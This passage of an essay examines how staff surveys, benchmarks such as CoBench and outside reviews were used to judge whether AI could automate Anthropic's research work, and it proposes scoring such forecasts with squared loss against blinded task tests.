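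Staff opinion had changed a lot since February. According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers now said that AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. In February, such answers would have stopped Anthropic from ruling out the threshold. By August, the company was considering a harder question, whether AI could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers, and it still concluded that AI could not.

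Anthropic also had a new test for that question, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of problems the company has already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for another recent model, Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

A measured score is harder to slant than an opinion, and Anthropic appears to have relied less on its survey than it did in February. Interpreting the score still takes judgment, because someone had to choose the 85% threshold, just as the designer of the earlier test suite chose 0.6. Opinion was also used where no test existed. For example, the report's estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

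METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had by mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic were looking at much the same surveys and tests, so better survey answers alone would probably not have settled whether the pace had doubled.

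### Who gets asked

Forecasts of extinction are even more sensitive to the choice of respondents. In April 2023 Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, surveyed its own staff, and 23 people answered. Their median probability of human extinction from AI was well above 50%. In Grace and colleagues' survey later that year, AI researchers in general gave medians of 5% to 10% for similar questions. Most people who join a company like Conjecture are already worried about AI, so the result is weak evidence of what they learn by working there. The survey was also very small, and opinions in the field may have changed in the more than three years since.

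In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

That could be because company researchers see stronger models before anyone else does. It could also be because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join AI companies, or because their shares would be worth more if they were right. The interviews can't show which explanation is correct. Scoring forecasts over time could distinguish the first explanation from the others, since people with better information should better predict the next year's benchmark results.

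### What squared loss could have scored

Very few of these questions came with a plan for finding out who was right.

| What staff were asked | When it could have been scored | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could Opus 4.6 replace an L4 within three months? (February 2026) | May 2026 | A written percentage and an agreed test |
| How much more do you produce with Mythos Preview? (March 2026) | Within weeks | A trial in which some people work without AI |
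| How much time will AI save you? (METR's trial, 2025) | At the end of the trial | Nothing |
| Could AI replace junior staff within several months? (August 2026) | Early 2027 | A written percentage, an agreed test and a fixed date |
| Will automation lead to explosive growth? (interviews, 2025) | Some years from now | A probability, a definition and a date |
| Will AI cause human extinction? (Conjecture, 2023) | Never, if the answer is yes | Anybody to collect the payment |

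The L4 question was the most important of these and would not have been hard to repair. Anthropic could have announced in February that in May it would give Opus 4.6, with the best scaffolding available, a random sample of 50 tasks from the work of newly hired L4 researchers. Reviewers would decide which results were good enough without knowing whether a person or the model had done each task. Staff would forecast the share of tasks the model passed, and squared loss would elicit the mean of each person's beliefs about that share. Anthropic would have to run the test whatever the forecasts were, because if it ran the test only when staff thought the model might pass, the sceptics' forecasts would go unscored.

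The proxy would still differ from the job. A model might pass most of the sampled tasks and fail at choosing which to do first, one of the gaps staff reported in February. But comparing 16 written forecasts of the share with the result three months later would have shown how much the company should trust the same people's judgement of its next model.

Company records could also settle some forecasts. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement. Staff could forecast the junior share for the next six months, and the company could check the result in its files. However, hiring also depends on budgets and on managers, some of whom would be among the forecasters. A manager who forecast a low share could make the forecast come true by not hiring anyone junior.
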